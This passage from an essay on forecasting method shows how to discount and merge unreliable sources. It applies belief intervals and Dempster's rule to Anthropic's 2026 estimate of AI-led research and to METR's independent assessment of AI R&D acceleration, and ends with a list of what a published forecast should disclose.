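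As with the earlier updating problem, the irrelevant toss changes nothing if the forecaster updates the developer's own function before discounting. The forecaster can also require every function in the set to treat the coin and S as independent. That is easy to justify for a coin, but the forecaster would have to argue for independence in the case of a new benchmark result that merely seems unrelated to S.

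### Anthropic's figure for AI-led research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, a figure many forecasters of AI progress would like to use. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

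The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, where a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI does most of the work. Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none at AL5. It drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

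The forecaster first states a claim that outsiders could check. Let L be the claim that independent raters with access to the same records would put at least 20% of the August work at AL4 or above. Anthropic's figure of 26% is above that threshold and comes with no stated uncertainty, so the forecaster records a probability of 1 for L before discounting. The forecaster can also discount the share itself, which must lie between 0% and 100%. The weights below are illustrative.

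| Weight on Anthropic's figure | Probability of L | Expected share of AI-led work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 | 8% to 78% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 | 16% to 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 21% to 41% |

No matched pair exists for this measure, so any weight has to be based on the method and the incentives. The raters come from the same family as the systems they rate, which is a reason for a low weight. The incentives are less clear. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it may have benefited from reporting rapid automation, but such reports also invite calls for regulation.

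The company's record on a related subject suggests that its errors can go in either direction. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's August report then stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version described a factor above 2 as plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

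The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff told METR that AI contributed mainly by assisting them and less through fully autonomous work.

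That finding is compatible with L but provides little evidence about it, because work that Claude leads under supervision is not fully autonomous. The forecaster should record METR's evidence about L as the interval 0 to 1, which leaves the discounted interval unchanged under intersection or Dempster's rule.

The 26% is an equally poor guide to the pace of research. If tasks are done one after another, and the 26% that Claude leads took no time while the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would also require large gains in the other 74%, or some other cause.

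A forecaster interested in pace should therefore state a second claim, A, that Anthropic's progress in October 2026 was at least 1.5 times as fast as in the earlier period. METR gave no probability for A, but its range of 1.3 to 3 allows a rough conversion. If we assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 2, and that the range holds between 50% and 90% of the probability, then A has a probability between 0.68 and 0.87.

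Anthropic had also reported a factor of 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR included unreleased models and so got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Both figures come from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, so they are not independent. The table treats 1.7 as an unqualified assertion of A and compares two ways of merging the reports. The weights are again illustrative.

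| Weight on Anthropic | Weight on METR | A, evidence may overlap (cautious rule) | A, evidence independent (Dempster's rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.61 to 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.61 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 to 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.97 |

The cautious rule is the better choice because the sources share so much data. In the first two rows it returns METR's discounted interval, so the weight on Anthropic makes no difference. The midpoint, 0.75, would be a reasonable forecast on a platform that requires a single number. A higher threshold would give a much less favourable answer, because on this reading of METR's estimate a full doubling has only even odds before discounting.

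A weight of 0.9 for METR is open to challenge. In its favor, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. It also had access to substantial data, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists, including scores for unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. METR also warned that the index could exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

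Other internal evidence deserves hardly any weight. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

For L, the most useful next step would be for outsiders to re-rate a random sample of the work records, which would test both the claim and the reliability of Claude's ratings. If the true share is 26%, a sample of 100 records has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, too large to distinguish 26% from 20% with confidence. With 400 records, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such measures. For A, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the effects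 of automation as well as its extent, including whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research.

### What a published forecast should disclose

The essay on extinction forecasts argues that probabilities carry no authority by themselves, and that a government acting on one owes the public an explanation. A discounted interval is open to the same objection if its author publishes only the two ends. Readers can check or redo the calculation if the forecast includes the following:

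1. The full claim, with its date, threshold and scoring rule, and who would decide whether it was true.
2. Each source's figure as originally stated, and the assumptions used to convert it into a probability of the claim.
3. The reliability weight for each source, the evidence for it, and the lowest weight the forecaster considers defensible.
4. What replaced the discarded share of each report. If it was an informed prior, the forecast should show how much of the result comes from that prior.
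5. The merging rule, any evidence the sources share, and the result under at least one other rule. With Dempster's rule, this includes the mass discarded as contradictory.
6. The final interval, along with any single number submitted to a platform and the method used to choose it.
7. The probability at which a decision would change, and the test result that would move the interval past it.
8. Any financial ties between the sources, and any evidence that the forecaster relied on but readers cannot see.

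Readers most need to know the distance to a threshold when an estimate is close to it. "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "about 1.97" could describe the same estimate, but only the second shows how little the estimate would have to change to cross the threshold. METR's assessment is a useful model for reporting undisclosed evidence because it includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.
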